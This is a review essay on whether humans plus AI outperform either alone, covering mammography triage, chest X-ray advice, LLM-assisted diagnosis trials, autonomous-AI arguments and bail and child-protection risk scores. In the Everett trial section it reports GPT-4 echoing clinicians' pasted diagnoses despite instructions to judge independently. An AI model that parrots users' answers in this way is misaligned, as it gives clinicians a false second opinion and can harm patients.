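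### Chest X-rays with AI advice

MASAI's radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it, but in an experiment with chest X-rays, AI advice made radiologists no more accurate on average. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) asked 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays drawn from 324 past cases at Stanford. They varied whether the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the image.

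Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of each answer by how well it agreed with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

Unlike MASAI, this study also measured the AI alone. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's, but this added about as much error as it removed. By contrast, seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. In the paper's August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an ideal combination of the two judgments would have scored 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. Together, the radiologists and the AI had enough information to beat either one alone, but the radiologists didn't combine it well.

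They made two mistakes. First, they gave the AI's evidence only about 30% as much weight as their own. That wastes good advice, but by itself it shouldn't make anyone less accurate, because they still move toward the right answer, just not far enough.

The second mistake, which economists call correlation neglect, can make people less accurate. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although both judgments came largely from the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks disease is possible, and the AI then gives a probability of 40%. That is higher than for most X-rays, so it looks like a second warning, but the AI probably based it on the same shadow. A radiologist who has already taken the shadow into account might do better to treat the 40% as mild reassurance. In the experiment, when the AI's estimate was between 20% and 60%, radiologists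 on average raised their own estimates when a correct calculation would have lowered them.

As a result, the advice helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. It did harm when the AI was unsure, or when the radiologist had been confident, without AI, that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked who should handle each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. For each level of the AI's score, they chose the option that best balanced accuracy and cost. For airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a miss is very expensive, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The researchers conclude that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist working without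 it.

That advice holds only if the radiologists keep making the same mistakes. If they weighed the predictions correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. The participants had read about the system and seen fifty examples of its output, but the experiment did not test whether training or long experience would improve their use of it. The calculation also covers only one disease at a time. If an AI system rules out a cloudy patch, a radiologist may still have to check the image for other problems, such as a broken rib.

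Later work on other scans is more favourable to assisted reading. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Chen and colleagues in which AI assistance cut reading time by 27% and raised sensitivity by 12% in relative terms. In the Agarwal experiment, by contrast, the AI slowed radiologists by about 4%. The 2026 paper also examines hospitals' use of AI to find pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs). Each radiologist's caseload doubled without a significant rise in patient deaths, but the paper does not yet estimate how much of this the AI caused.

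MASAI differed from the chest experiment in several ways that could explain its better result. Its radiologists examined the image before seeing the marks, used the software for many months, and found out whether the women they recalled had cancer. They also knew from the score which images deserved extra care. Nobody has tested which of these differences matters most.

### Letting the AI read some images alone

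MASAI used risk scores to divide the radiologists' time, but a radiologist still read every case. A hospital could instead let the AI clear the lowest-risk images without anyone looking at them. This suits mammography better than chest X-rays, because breast screening looks for one disease, and most people screened don't have it.

The difficulty is where to set the threshold for skipping an exam. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification of normal exams with artificial intelligence?* tested several thresholds on 2,652 past exams, which an early AI system had scored from 1 to 10. If radiologists skipped every exam scoring 5 or less, they would have 47% fewer to read but would skip 7% of the exams with cancer. Skipping only exams scoring 1 or 2 would leave them 17% fewer to read, and they would skip 1% of those with cancer.

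A recent Spanish trial called AITIC tried this with 31,301 women and the same software as MASAI. The AI labelled 19,917 exams normal with no human review, and two radiologists with AI support read the other 11,384, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. This strategy required 22,768 readings instead of 62,602, a reduction of 63.6%. It still found more cancers than the usual one, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Radiologists also read every exam in the usual way, so two people still looked at the images of any woman whose cancer the AI dismissed.

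German data support the same conclusion. In a study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which reported the study, also calculated that if nobody had read the 56.7% of exams that the AI tagged as normal, detection would still have been higher than without AI, and recalls lower.

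An earlier test on past German images did include the AI alone. It caught 84.6% of cancers, while the average unaided radiologist caught about 87%. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that screening performance improved when the AI cleared the normal cases and helped radiologists with the rest. This is some of the most direct evidence for complementarity in mammography, although the images were old and no patient's care depended on the result.

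These studies support Agarwal and colleagues' recommendation to let the AI decide the clear cases, but they give less support to the recommendation to hide its predictions from radiologists on the rest. In both MASAI and AITIC, radiologists with AI support for the riskier images found more cancers than double reading without AI did. But neither trial tested having the AI sort the images and radiologists read the riskier ones unaided, so hiding the predictions might have worked even better.

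Some companies and health services are already moving towards less human reading. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* describes a new certification that lets Vara's software decide on its own that an exam is clearly normal. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration has not cleared Transpara for that use, according to its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, in *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*.

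Britain is testing a more cautious design, in which AI replaces the second radiologist and the first still reads every image. One British trial of this design found equivalent performance with 46% less human reading, according to *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026). *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which is due to enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites.

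## Doctors diagnosing with language models

The software in the breast-screening trials looks for one disease in one kind of image. A large language model can read a written account of almost any patient and suggest a diagnosis, tests and treatment. It does much of the same work as the physician, so it is less obvious what each of them adds.

Researchers in medical computing have tended to assume that a person and a computer together do better than either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a commentary in a BMJ journal, calls this the fundamental theorem of informatics and acknowledges that recent results contradict it.

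### GPT-4 alone beat the doctors who used it

The best-known of those results comes from a trial that is old by AI standards. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases. The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data. All the physicians could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4.

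For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so GPT-4 may have slightly raised or lowered scores.

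The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone. Its median score was 92%, and they estimated that it outscored the unaided physicians by 16 points. That estimate is rough (the interval runs from 2 to 30 points) because it rests on three runs through the same six cases. But the physicians who could use GPT-4 scored almost no higher than the unaided physicians.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while more than a quarter of the physicians had used a language model once or never. Physicians may also have stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

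Goh and colleagues warned against taking the result as an argument for diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had already selected and summarised the facts of each case, so GPT-4 never had to interview a patient or work out which details mattered.

### Changing the procedure

If the problem was how physicians used GPT-4, a better procedure should help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 clinicians in the winter of 2024–25, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They kept the same cases, scoring and model, but gave GPT-4 standing instructions to judge each case independently, set out where its answer agreed and disagreed with the clinician's, and criticise each diagnosis.

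In one group the AI gave its opinion first, and the clinicians averaged 85%. In the other group the clinicians answered first and averaged 75%, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise, which raised their average to 82%. The paper gives the average for the AI alone as 90% in one place and 87% in another, and the gap between the AI and the teams was not statistically significant. The new procedure therefore brought clinicians close to the AI's accuracy, but there is no evidence that the teams did better than the AI.

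Some of the improvement may have causes other than the AI. The trial had no separate group working without AI. The 75% comes from the clinicians' first answers, before they looked at the case again, and a second look can help even without advice. These clinicians were also more used to language models than those in the earlier trial.

The scoring also suits a language model, because 15 of the 19 points are for listing plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. A doctor in a hurry may leave some of that out and still know what is wrong. The other 4 points are for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. On those points, seeing the AI's opinion raised the clinicians' scores in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

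On those same four points, the group that saw the AI's opinion first did about 9 percentage points better than the group that answered first. This is surprising, because asking people to answer before they see the advice is a common precaution against automation bias. The likely reason is that clinicians who answered first pasted their answers in along with the case, and GPT-4 tended to repeat them despite its instructions. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of a clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had been given them and 3% when it had not. A second opinion is much less useful if it repeats the first. Mammography software doesn't have this problem, because it is never given the radiologist's opinion. With a language model, the simplest remedy would be to withhold the clinician's answer until the model has given its own.

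### Treatment decisions and training

GPT-4 helped more in a trial about treatment. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases about how to manage a patient. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2), according to a review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra thought may account for part of the gain. The review cautions that the cases or the scoring could explain why this trial found a benefit and the diagnostic one didn't.

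A trial in Pakistan found a much larger gain. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes 58 physicians who had all taken a course in AI, including how to use language models. Those with access to a model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial measured the effect of giving trained doctors access to a model. It can't show how much the training contributed, although the paper presents the result as evidence that doctors need AI education. The unaided doctors also had far more room to improve than the Americans, who scored about 75% on a similar test. Even after training, the doctors with AI scored 11.5 points below the model alone.

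### Where the good advice goes

A trial with kidney specialists and other doctors is the clearest example of doctors with AI diagnosing less accurately than the AI alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recorded each doctor's answer before and after a suggestion from GPT-5. An answer counted as right if its top three diagnoses included the correct disease. Doctors were right 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% with it, while GPT-5 alone was right 77.1% of the time.

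In 178 answers, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors accepted the correction in 85 of them and kept a wrong answer in the other 93. Of 69 answers that were right at the start, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to include answers that GPT-5 agreed with, so the risk from wrong advice was somewhat higher than one in 69. Still, these doctors made far more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, so warning them to be careful with AI would probably have made the team worse.

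The gain over unaided doctors may be larger than it would be in practice, because the doctors without AI had no other reference sources to consult.

A rheumatology trial found the opposite problem. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (September 2026) reported on a test of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. Among 82 physicians, those with the tool named the right disease 33.3% of the time, compared with 35.0% for those without it. The tool alone also scored 33.3%. The physicians who used it took 94 seconds per case instead of 206, and their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, far above their accuracy. The researchers found signs of substantial over-reliance on the AI and little under-reliance. The trial used only three cases, all of uncommon diseases, so it is limited evidence about accuracy in general, but it is worrying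 that doctors using the tool were faster and more confident without being more accurate.

Another small rheumatology trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, found a rare case of complementarity. In the trial, 68 students worked on three cases. Those with GPT-4o got the diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it, and they also did better than GPT-4o alone. Students are unlikely to have more to contribute than experienced physicians, but they may have been more willing to take advice, or the three cases may have happened to suit them.

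| Participants and model | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 US physicians, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 70 US clinicians, GPT-4 with a set procedure | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (clinician first) | 87–90% |
| 58 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% |
| 97 doctors, kidney cases, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| 82 physicians, rheumatology, Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
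| 68 medical students, rheumatology, GPT-4o | 32.4% | 77.5% | below 77.5% |

The first three rows give scores on a marking scheme and the last three give the share of correct diagnoses, so results can't be compared across rows. Within rows, augmentation is common and complementarity appears once.

Reviews that pool such trials also find a modest average benefit over unaided doctors. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a gain of 4.88 points on combined scores for diagnosis and treatment. Only two studies went into that figure, and the researchers would expect a new study to find anything from a loss of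 32 points to a gain of 41, so the average is nearly useless for predicting the result at a particular hospital. The same review found that AI help improved medical notes, but factual errors remained frequent, at roughly 26% to 36%.

Many studies can't show complementarity because they leave out the AI's performance on its own. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of all kinds of medical AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. About 86% of the 140 studies reported a positive result, but many of those results were for speed or user satisfaction, and few studies followed patients to see whether they fared better.

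### Trials with real patients

Diagnosing from a written case doesn't involve seeing a patient. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to real practice by having physicians conduct simulated consultations with and without live help from an AI system. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. Two studies in Africa tested language models on real patients who had come to a clinic for treatment.

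Clinical officers with a three-year diploma provide much of Kenya's primary care. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a language model built into the electronic medical record (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial covered 16 clinics and more than 9,000 patients in 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

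After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before adjustment, failure was more common with AI, probably because the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. The researchers concluded that the system was safe and that any benefit is probably modest. About 98% of patients in both groups avoided treatment failure, so there was little room for a larger benefit.

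The AI group did write better notes. The odds that experts rated the recorded diagnosis as appropriate were about 70% higher, as were the odds for the treatment plan. The experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the system had raised its most serious kind of alert, and judged its advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. As with the kidney cases, the clinical officers left much of the good advice unused, following the system's advice fully in only 20% of the 1,000 cases and partly in another 57%.

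Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two Nigerian clinics draft a care plan for each patient, then let them revise it after feedback from a language model. On-site physicians examined the same patients, and laboratory tests showed whether they had any of several common conditions. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* reports that the workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients and were pleased with the advice. But on average, the revised plans were not significantly closer to the physicians' decisions, and the workers detected the tested conditions no more reliably. They were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation when the physician agreed with it than when the physician disagreed.

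That last finding helps reconcile the trials. Some doctors ignore the AI too much and others trust it too much, but the Nigerian health workers acted on plenty of its advice and gained little because they could barely tell good advice from bad. A team can't outperform its AI when its human members judge the advice that poorly.

### The argument for AI alone

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published an essay proposing to take the doctor out of some of these decisions. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

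1. AI already rivals or beats physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.
2. Where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people and AI together.
3. So at these five tasks, AI alone will probably give better care than a physician, with or without AI.

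Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes people who expect AI to be ready to work alone in "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The oncologist Vinay Prasad finds the essay's thesis plausible. He replies that people who profit from what they recommend write most of the essays in JAMA, and he would welcome a rebuttal to each by someone with no such interest. The American Medical Association (AMA), which leads the opposition, represents the people whose work is in question. These interests are a reason to check the evidence closely, though they don't settle whether the argument is right.

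#### Does AI beat doctors at the five tasks?

Medical Economics lists some of the studies behind the first premise. In 159 simulated consultations, physicians who judged the transcripts rated Google's system AMIE well above human doctors at taking a history. OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. A Microsoft system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, and at lower cost, but the physicians had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access that doctors have in hospitals.

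The essay concedes that most of its evidence comes from simulations. This matters, according to a comment published with Prasad's post, because an expert prepares each simulated case before the AI sees it, collecting and checking the facts and leaving out what is irrelevant. Real records contain old mistakes copied from one note to the next, and the commenter describes one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. The comment also cites an experiment in which researchers planted a single false detail in the clinical material, and leading models repeated or elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of their answers.

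Bentegeac and colleagues cite a large review with similar findings. Language models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinicians were experienced. However, a review of published studies inevitably describes older models. The essay notes the same limitation in its own evidence, most of which predates models that reason at length before they answer.

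One of the examples does involve real patients. In a 2023 trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. The trial was a success, but adjusting one drug is a much narrower task than diagnosing an illness.

The first premise is therefore strong for diagnosis from a prepared case, where AI's lead is often large, but much weaker for gathering the case information, which is one of the five tasks.

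#### Do doctors make a better AI worse?

For the second premise, the essay relies on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues and on a review of 52 clinical studies. The review found that teams of clinicians and AI did no better than the clinician or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which summarises the same review, adds that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either handed the case to the other.

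Most of the three-arm trials in the table also support the premise, but the size of the loss varies widely. It was large when Goh and colleagues simply gave physicians a chatbot, and too small to detect when Everett and colleagues organised the exchange. So "a doctor makes it worse" applies only to particular ways of working together, some of which were poor.

The essay offers two reasons for the loss. One is algorithm aversion, which is distrusting a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This fits the doctors who rejected 93 correct suggestions from GPT-5, but not the physicians in the Prof. Valmed trial, who relied on the AI too much. The other is deskilling, the loss of abilities that doctors no longer practise. Researchers have reported this among endoscopists who got used to AI-assisted colonoscopy. If it is common, doctors will contribute less over time even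 if the AI stops improving.

The comment on Prasad's post raises a deeper objection, that in a written case the doctor knows nothing the AI doesn't and can't question a relative or find that the record is wrong. Having the patient's history made radiologists more accurate in the chest X-ray experiment. Trials with written cases remove that advantage. Their finding that doctors add little may be right for second opinions on a finished file, where the doctor has no extra information, but it is poor evidence about a doctor who examines the patient.

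#### Would better answers mean better care?

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), objects that performing a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. He asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. The AMA's framework lists human connection, clinical judgment and responsible oversight of technology as the physician's lasting duties.

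This reply is weaker than it looks, because the essay claims only that AI will be better at cognitive tasks and accepts that surgery and childbirth need people. Comforting a frightened patient also takes a person, but that person doesn't have to choose the drug. Prasad imagines a cancer patient getting treatment decisions from an AI and home visits from a nurse with an excellent bedside manner, and suspects that the essay would favor this over a trip to a specialist's clinic. Whyte's objection shows that somebody has to be with the patient, but not that a doctor must make or approve each diagnosis.

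In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that decades of attempts to improve hospitals have repeatedly shown that doing better on a measurable step, such as following a guideline, doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Ranji cites the Kenyan trial, in which the notes got better but the rate of treatment failure did not.

Emanuel and co-authors could answer that the Kenyan trial tested a team rather than AI alone. The clinical officers left much of the AI's advice unused, as Emanuel and co-authors predict people will, and nobody knows how the patients would have fared if the AI had decided. That is fair, but it shows only that the trial doesn't refute them. To support their conclusion, they would need a trial that compares the health of real patients treated by AI alone, by doctors alone, or by both. The insulin trial comes closest, but it covered only one drug. For diagnosis,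 their conclusion remains a forecast. Epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, quotes them as saying it is "unsettling but seems probable".

Such a trial would be difficult to run under present rules. According to epocrates, insurers have no way to pay for care without a clinician, and regulation and liability law assume a supervising human. Emanuel told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that refusing to accept AI's growing role only delays the discussion of how to use and pay for it. Hospitals have a strong legal and financial reason to keep a doctor's name on each decision, whether or not the doctor improves it.

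## Risk scores in bail and child-protection decisions

It is hard to tell how well judges and software perform together, because a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released, whereas a doctor often learns later whether a diagnosis was right. Social workers face a similar difficulty when they decide which reports of child abuse to investigate.

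The software in this section is simpler than the systems doctors use. It is mostly a statistical formula that turns facts from a person's record into a risk score.

### How a score enters the decision

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether a person under arrest can go home before trial, and on what conditions. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between release on a signed promise and cash bail, which the defendant must deposit to get out. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history, but not race or gender. It gives one score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a warning for violent crime. A second formula combines these with local considerations, such as the county's resources and tolerance of risk, to recommend cash bail or release, but the judge can override the recommendation.

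A recommendation can influence a judge even if the prediction behind it stays the same, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive one. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences a decision can have for the judge. For example, a judge may find it safer to release someone if the official advice was to do so.

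At a child-protection hotline, staff hear an allegation, look up the family's records and decide whether to send an investigator. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, they also see a score from 1 to 20, based partly on the chance that the authorities will later remove the child from home. The software labels the highest-risk cases "mandatory", but staff can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studies a Colorado county that gives its staff more freedom. Teams of about five social workers discuss each report until they agree, and they don't have to consult the score.

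### The outcomes nobody sees

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 10 of the 70 commit a crime before trial. An algorithm would also have released 70, including 60 of the people the judge released. Seven of those 60 commit a crime. The other ten stay in jail, so nobody knows how many of them would have committed one. The algorithm's total could therefore be anywhere from 7, which is better than the judge's 10, to 17, which is much worse.

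The decision determines which cases ever get a known outcome, or label. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, and it can make a large data set almost useless. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) filled in the missing outcomes for 62 judges, first with the best case and then with the worst. They found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

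An experiment gets round part of the problem. Suppose a court shows the judge the score in a random half of its cases. Let $N$ be the number of defendants in each half who would behave if released. Nobody knows $N$, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. If the judge releases 600 of these people without the score and 630 with it, the numbers held needlessly are $N - 600$ and $N - 630$:

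$$(N - 600) - (N - 630) = 30$$

Using the score prevented 30 needless detentions, whatever the value of $N$. The opposite mistake, releasing someone who then offends, can be observed directly. So the experiment can show whether the score reduces the judge's mistakes, but not how many the judge makes in total.

### The Dane County trial

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to a Dane County trial of 1,891 first arrests that randomised whether the judge saw the assessment. The table shows how often the judge and the formula agreed.

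| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Judge released, formula recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Judge set cash bail, formula recommended release | 89 | 70 |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

Seeing the assessment reduced the judge's disagreement with it from 30% of cases to 24%. But the trial found no sign of augmentation, as there was no significant change in the overall error rate, in needless cash bail or in releases followed by a new arrest.

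No defendant had bail set by the formula alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate limits on how well it would have done. They still concluded that it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge, with no clear reduction in new arrests. Its overall error rate would also have been significantly higher than the judge's for non-white defendants.

These results partly reflect how strict the formula was. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25%. A stricter rule will usually recommend cash bail for more people who would have behaved without it. The same scores with a more lenient cut-off might have done better. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against the recommendations the county used than against the predictions behind them.

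The evidence is also limited because the published analysis uses interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis evaluated only one judge. In a longer version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave the same facts about each defendant to the language model Llama 3, which was also harsher than the judge and made more mistakes. Llama 3 is now more than two years old, so its poor results are weak evidence about current models.

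### Judges who override the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues separated how well judges predict from how strict they are by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They studied 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. Judges there see risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain, which they can override for any reason and did in 18% of cases. They released 54% of the defendants the algorithm would have detained and detained 12% of those it would have released.

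The researchers estimated the missing outcomes by comparing judges. The court assigns judges by shift, so each sees a similar mix of defendants. Some judges release nearly everyone, and the misconduct rate among their defendants (missed court dates or new arrests) is a good guide to what would happen if the court released everyone. The researchers extended the trend in misconduct across judges to a release rate of 100%, then repeated the calculation for defendants below each level of risk. This gave them the expected misconduct rate at any release rate if the algorithm chose whom to release.

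They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. At the judges' own release rates, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing people at random, though this estimate is less certain (standard error of 14 points). A more cautious calculation, which relied less on extrapolation, still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

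The remaining 10% of judges, who saw the algorithm's scores, did better than the algorithm alone. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so this wasn't just luck. Whether the scores improved these judges' decisions is unknown, because there were no decisions made without them to compare.

Human judgment looks worse in the city study than in the Dane County study, but the two are compatible. The Dane County judge may have been a good one, and the formula there had a strict cut-off that the city study would have adjusted for. Neither study makes a strong case for just giving judges scores. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

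#### What the better judges knew

The better judges differed from the others in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Court records also show that weaker judges put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little on warnings from the court's own staff, for example that a defendant might harm a witness. They set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often required counselling or treatment for addiction. Weaker judges also became more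 likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been accused of a serious violent crime.

Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Angelova and colleagues describe their evidence on why some judges were better as suggestive, and using it to choose judges would be risky.

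The better judges' advantage came mostly from parts of the written report that the algorithm ignored, such as notes on mental illness or homelessness. It did not come from meeting the defendant, because judges in this city usually decide from the report before the hearing. A newer algorithm could read those notes too, which might leave the best judges with less to add, but nobody has tested this on these cases.

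### Child protection: a score that helped

Grimon and Mills found more encouraging results in Colorado. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly selected which families' scores social workers could see. The study covered 4,681 children. They measured success using hospital records from across the state, which exist whether or not anyone investigated the family. This avoids much of the selective-labels problem, although an investigation can itself change what happens to a child.

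Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, a result that narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse or neglect was 0.05 standard deviations lower, which just meets that standard (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. A benefit is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

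The teams got this result by choosing better among children at the same level of risk, not by obeying the score. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without it, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate children with high scores. Investigators who visited found injuries on about 11% of children in the group with scores and 6% in the other group.

The likely explanation is that the formula summarised the family's history but did not cover the new allegation, so the teams could concentrate on what had changed. Their notes mentioned custody, siblings and recent events more often, and nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases. A high score might mean only that the agency already knew the family well, in which case another visit would add little.

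Grimon and Mills conclude that the team would also beat the algorithm alone, which would make this a case of complementarity, but this conclusion is less secure. They could not let the algorithm decide, because the law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the score, so they estimated what would have happened if it had picked the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favoured the algorithm, the team still did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The algorithm also could not take account of the call that prompted the decision, and a system that could read the allegation would be harder to beat.

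### When the score was wrong

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers study whether staff could do without a correct score. After the county introduced its tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the scores staff saw were sometimes too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made.

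Staff often compensated for scores that were too low. Among cases displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. These seem to have been good choices, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low and for 15% of the other investigated families.

Staff were less successful with false alarms. They investigated 57% of the cases wrongly labelled mandatory, compared with 66% of all cases labelled mandatory. They needed a supervisor's approval to override the label, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

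The staff probably didn't know the software was faulty. They could hear the caller and look up the original records, so a case with an artificially low score still looked serious. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people trained with the score from the start would do as well, which can't be determined from the study. It also measures success mainly against the corrected score, which can be wrong too. Still, it shows that keeping people involved can limit the damage from a failure nobody has noticed, provided they have their own source of information.

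### Liberty against safety

Comparing judges and algorithms by their mistakes requires deciding how bad each kind of mistake is. Needless detention jails someone who has not been convicted, and a wrong release may put a victim in hospital. In the Dane County trial, the judge alone was clearly better than the formula if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. At lower ratios, the results were inconclusive.

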